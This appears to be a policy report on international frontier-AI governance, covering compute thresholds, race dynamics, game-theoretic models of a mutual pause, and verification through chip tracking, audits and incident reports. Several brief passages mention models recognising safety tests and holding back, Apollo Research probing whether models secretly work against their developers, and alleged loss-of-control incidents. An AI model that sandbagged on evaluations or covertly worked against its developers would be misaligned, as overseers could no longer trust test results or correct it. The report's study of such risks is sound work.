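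Developers can also shift computation from training to use. A model can perform better with no extra training if it reasons at length, or generates many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it does much more computation for each answer. These figures are illustrative, but a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would fall below both the American and the European thresholds. Neither rule attached any obligation to computation during use.

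Developers can also stay below a threshold by adapting an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Some researchers have produced highly capable models by training existing ones on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger system. Training computation can be a poor guide to capability even when a company isn't trying to evade a rule. The Safety Report notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than it used for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

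Supporters of thresholds answer that regulators can revise them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI, accepts that innovation would soon make any fixed number outdated. It points out that the European Commission can update the EU's threshold without a full vote in Parliament. Scholefield and colleagues report that Biden's order gave a similar power to the commerce secretary, and that California's vetoed safety bill, SB 1047, would have given it to a state agency.

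An international body would find it harder to revise the threshold than these domestic authorities do, because a government that disliked the new threshold could refuse it or leave. A treaty could avoid annual arguments by lowering the threshold automatically unless the parties voted to keep it. But the drafters would have to choose how fast to lower it, and the estimates in the table differ by a factor of 30.

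Regulators also can't keep lowering a threshold forever. Each reduction brings smaller groups of chips under supervision, and Barnett thinks control based on computation would probably fail altogether if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Ansari therefore treats thresholds as a first screen and says regulators must also control how people run and use models. Barnett adds that running models at a dangerous scale might still require large clusters, which inspectors could already be watching.

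These reasons for waiting are weaker than they first seem. Algorithms will improve whether or not governments have a rule, so a government that waits three years will need a lower threshold and will have more computers to monitor. Governments would do better to keep numbers out of a treaty's main text and agree instead on who sets them, how often and on what evidence.

### The cost of restraining oneself

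A country that limits its own developers may lose ground to one that doesn't. The Trump administration put this concern in the title of its July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*. Chatham House researchers Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) set out the reasoning behind it in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. The winner of a race to artificial general intelligence could gain a strategic advantage that its rivals could never match. If so, a country that slowed down would risk a permanent loss in exchange for protection against harms that may not happen. Opponents of a moratorium often make this argument.

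Others share American officials' worry about competition. France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for the large models on which other products are built. Barnett, who wants governments to be able to restrain AI, accepts that a state slowing down alone risks falling behind its rivals.

Sceptics of regulation often prefer voluntary commitments. The White House and leading AI companies released one, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in 2026. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes it as "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered (Londono (2026), *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). A company can drop a voluntary commitment if a foreign rival pulls ahead, which is an advantage for anyone worried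 about competition. But this also makes the commitment weaker as a safety measure, because companies would be most likely to drop it when the race was closest.

How much of its lead a country would lose by restricting its own AI companies depends on the measure. ChinaTalk estimates that the United States is six to seven months ahead of China, so compulsory testing that delayed each release by three weeks would use up a small part of that lead. The delays wouldn't add up from one model to the next if companies kept training during the tests. A cap on training would reduce the lead far more, because the leader would have to stop while its rival caught up. Competition is therefore a strong argument against unilateral caps but a fairly weak one against testing or incident reports.

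Countries with no frontier developers to hold back worry more about losing investment or access to American models. Wilkinson and colleagues think this fear has made middle powers less keen on strict rules. They note that Britain's government promised to regulate AI but then concentrated on attracting American investment.

The usual reply is to make limits reciprocal, so that each side accepts a restriction only if the other does and both restrictions start on the same day. Neither side then gives the other an advantage, but each has to be confident that the other is complying. Barnett's version would ban training above a compute threshold, gather large chip clusters into monitored data centres and let other states verify the arrangement.

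Checking compliance can also create a competitive disadvantage. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Leicht points out that a developer may have strategic reasons to hide even a model's size or the amount of computation used to train it. The same limit can also affect countries differently. A cap just above today's frontier lets the follower catch up with the leader, while a lower one may leave the follower permanently behind. The United States and China could each suspect the other of choosing a cap to gain an advantage.

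Two common explanations of American reluctance are hard to reconcile. Leicht and the Chatham House researchers both say that the United States has little need for a treaty because it can regulate its own companies whenever it likes. The other explanation is that domestic regulation would give China an advantage. If so, the United States can't regulate freely, and a treaty that also bound China would serve it better than a domestic law. An official who thought AI needed no limits could consistently reject both a treaty and a domestic law, but that objection would be about the size of the risk, and reciprocal limits wouldn't answer it.

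### Weak agreements and false comfort

Governments may also do harm by signing an agreement that is too weak. UN bodies often decide by consensus, so their texts tend towards what the least willing state will accept. Critics made this complaint about the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, most existing efforts to govern AI go no further than transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and few try to constrain frontier capabilities.

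A weak agreement uses up the attention of the few government officials who understand frontier AI. Those who spend a year negotiating a communiqué can't spend it testing models. Governments are also short of money. When Britain announced its institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major AI companies spend in a week.

An agreement can also persuade people that someone has dealt with the problem. Ministers can point to a signed text when voters ask what they have done, and companies can point to their compliance. The danger may be greatest for agreements about testing, which sound more rigorous than declarations. If ten countries agree to accept one institute's results, and a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, all ten will make the same mistake. Without the agreement, some might have tested the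 model differently and noticed.

It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody can observe the stronger agreement that governments might otherwise have made. The argument also assumes that a stronger agreement was possible. If Chatham House is right that binding limits are close to impossible at present, a declaration isn't displacing a treaty. It may still displace domestic laws or preparations for a crisis, and the objection is stronger in those cases.

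Supporters reply that weak agreements can lead to stronger ones. Wilkinson and colleagues are scathing about summits, but they still think multilateral meetings give governments a common language and show that those governments are willing to act together. The value of a weak agreement depends largely on whether it produces trained testers, incident data or working contacts between governments. A statement of principles that produces none of these has little value unless it leads to something else.

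Governments can reduce the risk of false comfort by stating in an agreement what it doesn't do. In a testing agreement, for example, they could state that a good result doesn't certify a model as safe, as Britain's institute already does for its own evaluations.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues make the most developed case for waiting. They argue that rapid progress towards global rules may become possible only once the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. They do not think better-designed summits would solve the problem, because each of the main players has its own reasons not to agree.

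| Player | What holds it back |
|---|---|
| United States | It can regulate its developers at home, and currently prefers to shield them |
| China | It can't accept checks that expose confidential weights and training methods |
| European Union | It faces industry pressure and fears for growth, and others have not followed its rules |
| Middle powers | They want access to frontier technology and a share of the growth |
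| Developing countries | Many depend on American or Chinese technology and put access first |
| International bodies | They lack enforcement powers, technical capacity and money |
| AI companies | They hold most of the information and have commercial reasons to keep it |

Wilkinson and colleagues published this in March 2026, and parts of it are now out of date. Britain is now seeking an agreement through the G20, and the United States and China have discussed keeping the most advanced models away from terrorists. Neither effort has yet removed the obstacles to binding limits.

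A crisis could weaken these obstacles because leaders have to decide quickly and find it harder to block action, but it doesn't guarantee an agreement. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted hospitals across England. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority or a mechanism ready. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, yet governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines. Critical parts of the pandemic agreement that followed are non-binding or missing.

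Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases and the 2008 financial crisis that lasting reform is most likely when the problem is undeniable and harms all the major powers alike. Existing institutions and experts in the field who already have public authority also help. An AI crisis might easily fail to meet the first two conditions. Investigators could struggle to establish whether a model, its user or a foreign government had caused an attack, and China could blame the United States for a disaster that began in an American laboratory.

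They mostly recommend steps for governments to take before the crisis. States should draft treaty texts now, fixing the scope and main obligations but writing the rest as separate modules, so leaders can pick the parts that fit the emergency. They cite an American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, which was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. States should also agree on red lines, the levels or types of AI risk that they all consider unacceptable, and on what actions each breach would trigger.

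AI safety institutes would get formal, funded roles in a crisis and could host teams of experts from several countries. At home, governments would define when they could use emergency powers, such as demanding data from a company or temporarily restricting a system, and would keep those powers under judicial and democratic control. Developers would build in ways to shut a model down. Officials would set up back-channels between governments and practise with simulated crises.

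The report doesn't support waiting without this programme of preparation. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and warn that a world that waits for a crisis without preparing may get badly designed rules. The programme would also require some of the cooperation they consider so difficult, because they want states to settle the main obligations, and in general terms how to manage compliance, while the text is still a draft. If the United States and China could do that, the deadlock would already be weaker than the report suggests. If they can't, middle powers could write the drafts, but the two countries that matter most might have no stake in them.

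Critics of waiting for a crisis also object that some crises can't be undone. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how reversible each one is. He considers it almost impossible to reverse the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, or progress in algorithms. He rates states' refusal to accept verification and the political influence of AI companies as reversible. These are one author's judgements, but they suggest that even if the political obstacles that make waiting attractive later disappear, the technical losses during the wait would be permanent.

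Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett writes that a developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 advanced chips to train a model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a government could never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, an agreement has to control almost anyone with a small cluster and a copy, rather than a limited number of very large data centres.

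Leaders may also write bad rules in an emergency. Leicht expects AI agreements to come out of crises, and he cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning. Its negotiators pushed experts aside because the public wanted to punish Germany, and the result destabilised Europe for decades. His more hopeful example is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which dealt with one risk from one country and won Chinese and Russian support, but it didn't last. After an AI disaster, an angry public might demand a ban on the product involved and leave the more dangerous research alone. A text prepared in advance would help if leaders were willing to use it.

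Governments could also set their red lines well short of a disaster. For instance, they could agree that the prepared text takes effect when several institutes independently find that a model can do most of the work of building its successor. Limits on training might still work at that point. Such an agreement would be harder to negotiate, because the parties would be committing themselves before the public demanded it. A government whose own company had built the model would also have a strong reason to dispute the finding.

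## What formal models say about timing

The cases for leading and for waiting depend on the same few quantities. A single formula can show how large each quantity must be for one case to outweigh the other. The formula and numbers below are an illustration made for this report, not estimates.

A government is choosing between pushing for an agreement now and waiting until it knows whether the danger is real. Let

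- *p* be the chance that the danger is real;
- *L* be the loss if it is real and nobody acts;
- *C* be the cost of an agreement;
- *e*₀ and *e*₁ be the shares of the loss that an early and a late agreement avert, including the chance that other countries join;
- *w* be the chance that an agreement is still possible once governments know the facts.

A government that leads incurs *C* whether or not the danger proves real, so leading yields *p*·*e*₀·*L* − *C*. If it waits, it incurs *C* only when the danger proves real and an agreement is still possible, so waiting yields *p*·*w*·(*e*₁·*L* − *C*).

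Suppose there is a 10% chance that frontier AI will prove dangerous, in which case the loss is 1,000, and that an agreement costs 20. An early agreement would avert 40% of the loss, and a late one 60% because its drafters would know more. A government that leads bears the cost whether or not the danger is real, so its expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 − 20 = 20. A government that waits bears the cost only if the danger is real, so its expected gain is 0.1 × (0.6 × 1,000 − 20) = 58, multiplied by *w*, the chance that a late agreement is still reached. Waiting is therefore better only if *w* is above about 0.34. If the government can prepare while it waits, at a cost of 2, and this raises *w* from 0.3 to 0.6, its expected gain from waiting rises from about 17 to about 33, which is more than it would gain by leading.

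| | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 20 | 100 |
| Wait, with *w* = 0.3 | 17.4 | 52.2 |
| Prepare, then wait with *w* = 0.6 | 32.8 | 102.4 |
| Value of *w* above which waiting beats leading | 0.34 | 0.57 |

Preparing is the best option in both columns, but only by a small margin in the second. Once *p* passes about 0.35, leading is better, because a government that is fairly sure of the danger saves little by postponing the cost. At *p* = 0.1, preparation must raise *w*, the chance of a later agreement, above about 0.38 to beat leading. If it doesn't improve that chance at all, the 2 spent on preparation is wasted.

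The result is very sensitive to *e*₀, which depends on which country leads. An *e*₀ of 0.4 is high for a country that few others would follow. If it is 0.2, leading yields nothing at *p* = 0.1, and any chance of a later agreement makes waiting better. Under the same formula, the United States could therefore do better by leading and Canada by waiting. Nobody can derive *p* from the forecasts either, because forecasters disagree even about the pace of progress.

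The model has no dates, so *w* has to include the chance that disaster strikes before anyone knows the facts. Governments in the model learn everything at once and can't correct an early agreement later. The model also leaves out the possibility that an early agreement changes *w* by building trust or using up political will. The formula treats a 10% chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 100, although many people would accept a larger expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. Other countries appear only as a probability inside *e*₀ and *e*₁, but in reality they would choose their own response.

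### Two games

Game theorists usually model two rivals who can each hold back or race as being in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In an assurance game, each does best by matching the other. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the prisoner's dilemma to study a pause between two AI powers, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue for the assurance game.

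| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma (Gan) | Assurance game (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2.5 | 5 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 3.2 | 3 |
| Both race | 1.0 | Between 0 and 3 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0.6 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, setting an example achieves nothing. If one country holds back first, its rival still gets 3.2 from racing and only 2.5 from holding back. A first mover can help only by changing the payoffs, for instance by getting both sides to accept monitoring or penalties. With these numbers, if racing were sure to bring a penalty of more than 0.7, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

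In the assurance game, each country prefers to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races, so a first mover can change the outcome just by convincing its rival that it will hold back. Under some payoffs, for example, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. A government that opens its laboratories to inspectors might raise its rival's estimate above that level. But mutual racing is also stable, and two countries that distrust each other can get stuck there.

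Which game best models an AI race depends on whether the winner is also in danger. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each side's payoff is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone therefore loses, and competition drives safety work down to the minimum. But the payoff leaves out disasters that hit both sides, so it can't be used to predict how they would behave if they feared one. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous to everyone that it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

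Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad the shared disaster must be to turn one game into the other. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and assume that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, with their lower setting for technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

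- If losing control costs less than about 1.6, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, where a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other doesn't.

A government that thinks losing control would be three times as bad as winning would be good should therefore accept a mutual pause but refuse to pause alone. If the loser of the race keeps some of the benefits, the thresholds for both kinds of pause fall. When one country is well ahead, the leader may find it worthwhile to pause while the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

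The paper by Roussel and colleagues is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the paper's model, each country chooses only once, and neither can check what the other does. Roussel and colleagues also claim that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and institutions created in 2023 and 2024, and it includes the Biden order that Trump revoked.

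In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their speed continuously, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the more capable firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk, racing at full speed and keeping pace with safety knowledge are both stable. At high risk, keeping pace is still stable but racing at full speed is not. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain.

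In one of their middle-range examples, a leader that slows down while its rival never does gets a payoff of 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing. If the rival also slows down once it has caught up, the leader does better than if it had raced. The numbers are arbitrary, but the example illustrates that a leader can sometimes test a rival's intentions with little loss, provided that it can resume racing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint fails in this middle range if firms can hide new capabilities for too long, because a cheater builds up a larger lead before its rival responds.

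### Treaties that enforce themselves

Another problem with an agreement among many countries is that each can let the others do the work. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty between states. A treaty therefore lasts only if no member would gain by leaving, and it stops growing when no outsider would gain by joining.

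A chapter published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, applies Barrett's model to ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country benefits from the total cleanup but pays only for its own. Countries that join the agreement choose the amount of cleanup that is best for the members as a group, while outsiders consider only themselves.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
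|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If three countries have signed, a fourth would get 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out. If all ten have signed, a country that leaves raises its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600. The treaty therefore settles at three members and achieves only about 12% of the possible gain. Other versions of the model allow more members, but when many countries are involved, large treaties form only where cooperation adds little. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, concludes that cooperation is often hardest when it would do the most good. Countries then have a strong incentive to free-ride, and a penalty severe enough to deter them would also hurt the countries that impose it.

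The standard model underestimates participation in some real treaties. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, points out that it can't explain the wide membership of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, and lists additions that might, such as payments between countries and links to other issues. Another possible addition is trade restrictions on outsiders, which Barrett explains can make joining a treaty resemble a coordination game, in which every country wants to join once enough others have. A group of first movers that controls something outsiders need can start this process.

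Few countries matter for frontier AI, and the model gives a much better result for small groups. If there are only two countries, both sign. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore avoid the free-riding that limits larger treaties, but either country could still cheat. A coalition of middle powers fits the model less well, because new members without frontier developers would do little to reduce the danger from frontier AI.

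Governments can commit without acting alone by including a minimum-participation clause in a treaty, so that it takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) shows that countries tempted to free-ride may still choose such a clause, and that it can sustain a coalition of some of them. If the treaty in the ten-country example requires all ten to join, a country gets 20,000 if it joins with the others and 3,800 if it refuses, because then there is no treaty. Without the clause, it would get 32,600 as the only outsider.

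A similar clause strengthens the case for leading in the decision model. Suppose that the *e*₀ of 0.4 combines a 50% chance that the necessary countries join with an agreement that averts 80% of the loss if they do. Without the clause, the government pays 20 whether or not the others join, and leading yields 20. With it, the government pays only if they join, so its expected cost falls to 10 and leading yields 30. Waiting would then be better only if *w* were above about 0.52. For frontier AI, the clause would have to name the countries with the leading developers, since a required number of ratifications could be reached without them.

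The clause works only if countries believe it. Nine countries that had already ratified would get 16,600 each by going ahead without the tenth, so the tenth might bet that they would drop the condition. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* similarly describes pledges that depend on what others do as "cheap talk" if countries are free to break them.

Concerns about fairness can also prevent agreement. In the ten-country example, each member of a treaty that required six members would get 8,800, well above the 3,800 it would get without the treaty. But the four outsiders would get 15,800 each. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* reports experiments in which participation rules worked very well when they required everyone to join, but players often deliberately blocked profitable agreements that let some of them free-ride. If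 a country restrained its AI companies and its neighbours did not, its voters might object in the same way.

### How long a pause could last

Barrett's model does not include the danger that a rival secretly prepares to overtake the others. Gan focuses on that danger and asks how long two competing powers could keep a voluntary pause in frontier AI development.

The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. One country is the leader, and the follower is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already discovered. In the baseline, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month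 gap. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is

(1 ÷ *δ*) × ln(1 + *δG* ÷ *a*),

where *G* is the gap in capability, *δ* is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research.

Now suppose both countries agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research, and the follower secretly resumes. The leader must discover this and restart before the follower catches up. Gan calls the time it has to do so the response window. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause if the leader can restart immediately.

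Each country pays for monitoring that would detect a secret advance an average of *m* times a month. The payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma above. If the leader finds out in time, both countries return to racing and the cheater gets 1.0. If not, the cheater gets 3.2. A country that complies gets 2.5, before paying for monitoring.

Monitoring has to pass two tests:

1. It must deter cheating. The chance of escaping detection throughout a window of *w* months (here a length of time, not the probability used earlier) is e^(−*mw*). Compliance pays if e^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) is no more than 2.5 − 1.0, which requires *m* to be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*.
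2. It must be affordable. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing to each country, and monitoring costs each of them 27*m*. Neither will therefore accept an *m* above about 0.056.

Cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. With these numbers, the response window must be at least 6.89 months.

The window shrinks during the pause because the countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The gap in capability doesn't change, but a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power to cheat with. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. It drops below 6.89 months in month 18.9, and after that at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

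| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and each can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and no diffusion | Never possible |

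Equal safety research makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable, so both countries will pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. At 31.8 months in the case with cheaper monitoring, the pause is so close to its end that a secret advance could no longer succeed before the leader's scheduled restart, so this figure does not mark a breakdown.

The window keeps shrinking whatever the particular numbers, as long as compute grows and the frontier stays frozen. The conclusion that cooperation must eventually fail also requires the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to stay the same. The dates depend heavily on the values chosen for the model. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project.

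In the same project's scenario, developing a single frontier at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. When Gan uses that scenario's risks in the game, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that window, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The baseline also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that response time also shrank as computing power grew, and a year's worth of full-speed progress gave a cheating leader a decisive advantage, the baseline date would fall from month 18.9 to month 12.4. Doubling the length of the full-speed race from 18 to 36 months barely changes the baseline date.

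Two of the model's assumptions matter more than the exact dates. The first is that monitoring is sufficient if it makes cheating a losing bet on average. At that minimum level, a secret advance still has a 68% chance of success, a risk few defence ministries would accept. The second is that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In the baseline, the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the final milestone first, in month 39.6, so the follower would have little reason to cheat if only the finish mattered.

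Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra, write the calibration and simulation code, and edit the draft. Gan checked all the output and accepts responsibility for the content. A reader can reproduce the 6.89-month threshold with a calculator, but has to run the simulation to check the catch-up times.

The model counts months from the start of a pause, so its results don't measure how long governments can delay negotiations. They do show how much governments could gain by making monitoring cheaper before a pause begins. Halving the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months in the baseline. It also makes an agreement possible at the start between countries with equal computing power, which the baseline cost rules out. Whether inspectors can halve the cost in practice is a technical question outside the model.

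## Whether an agreement could be checked, and designs that start small

In Gan's model, cheaper monitoring lets a pause last longer, and two countries can buy as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for. In reality, inspectors in other fields already use some of the methods, but others exist only as research proposals. That looks like a good reason to wait, since whoever breaks a limit that nobody can check gains an advantage.

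How good the checks have to be depends on what an agreement asks for. A country's partners lose little if it withholds one of the test methods it promised to share, but they may lose a great deal if it secretly keeps training larger models after promising to stop. Governments have signed a ban with no verification, the Biological Weapons Convention, but a similar promise about AI would not reassure a government that expects its rival to cheat.

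### Chips and data centres

A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so inspectors could begin by tracking sales. Chip makers and sellers would report every transfer, and officials would compare the reports with customs and financial records. Satellite pictures, infrared imaging and data on electricity use would help them find the buildings that house the chips, which inspectors could then visit. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing, inspections and, last, devices built into the chips. An identifier in each chip could let a registry track its location, and firmware could detect when someone links chips into an unauthorised cluster. Both methods need more research, and governments might have to replace or refit chips already in use.

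The size of the search depends on the limit. Suppose that a chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run makes use of half of them. One chip then completes about 10²² operations in eight months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, which gives these rough figures:

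| Training threshold | H100s needed to reach it in eight months | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (President Biden's 2023 order) | 10,000 | $310 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | 1,000 | $31 million |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban proposed by Scher and colleagues) | 100 | $3 million |
| 10²² FLOP (their threshold for monitoring) | 1 | $31,000 |

A lower limit on training compute may be safer, but it is much harder to check. To catch a secret run above 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors have to find something like a large data centre. At 10²⁴, they have to find a hundred chips, which fit in one room. Scher and colleagues chose the 10²⁴ limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. It is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model anyone can download. Because such small clusters are hard to find, they would forbid anyone to keep more than the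 equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. A cluster of that size would take about four years to reach the limit.

A determined state could most easily hide chips by using ones it bought before the registry began or by keeping them at military sites that inspectors can't enter. With 500 hidden H100s, it could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven weeks, but it would need more than 12 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Finke (2026) also notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, so an annual survey could miss a new one until it was already running.

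### Training runs

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are being used for. Cloud companies already measure how much computation each customer uses, because they charge for it. Governments could require them to report large users and verify their identities, as banks do for their own customers. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could introduce these duties fairly readily. However, the reports would miss a government's own data centres and developers that own their chips.

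For those, inspectors need to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips, which still have to be developed, would later take over some of the work. A device that revealed how a chip was being used without revealing the model on it might also answer China's objection to exposing confidential weights.

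Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, because people can monitor the chips until devices can do so. If they are right, the extremely intrusive method now available is a bigger obstacle to a cap than missing technology. They acknowledge that this monitoring could leak sensitive information.

Better algorithms weaken any compute threshold, so the proposal would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. Interviews and whistleblowers would help to reveal violations. Few people may need watching. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX* cites a 2025 estimate by David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. But that estimate covers only people he would trust, and many more might learn to do the work. A state could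 also assign researchers to a secret programme and never declare them. Limits on research are the hardest part of the proposal to verify because an algorithm doesn't show up in customs records or satellite images.

### Developers' safety practices

Auditors can examine an AI company's security, risk governance and models. Security and governance audits are the most mature. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, visits nuclear facilities to review documents and ask staff how they understand the risks. Scholefield and colleagues think AI companies could face similar audits now.

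Tests of models are harder to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for instance, may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. A failed test is less reassuring, though, if the model can recognise the test and hold back. More broadly, Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress has outpaced several practices for overseeing frontier systems. It wants to develop best practice with companies first and turn it into formal standards later.

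Outside evaluators have also begun working inside a company. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

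Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that they get less than the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. The arrangement is still a useful trial of rules that an international inspectorate would need, such as those on who decides what is confidential.

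But it depends on OpenAI's consent, and governments often have no legal power to insist. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and to stop dangerous activity. China's government has wide authority over companies, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds no evaluator of frontier risks there with clear powers, so an American inspector would have no obvious Chinese counterpart.

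Audits also cover only the laboratories that a state declares, so a state could run an undeclared project elsewhere. It could also press its own regulator to overlook a bad result. Foreign inspectors would reduce the risk from such pressure, but they would need very good intelligence to find undeclared projects.

### Incident reports

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Before they can report incidents, both governments have to learn about them, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The voluntary White House accord commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no deadline for telling a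 regulator.

China has more extensive rules, but it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Delo reports that many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's most advanced models or its internal logs.

What is missing here is mostly legal rather than scientific. Some American states already require reports, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in implementing its frontier AI law will affect governance around the world. A common definition of an incident matters because there may be many of them. ITPro reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

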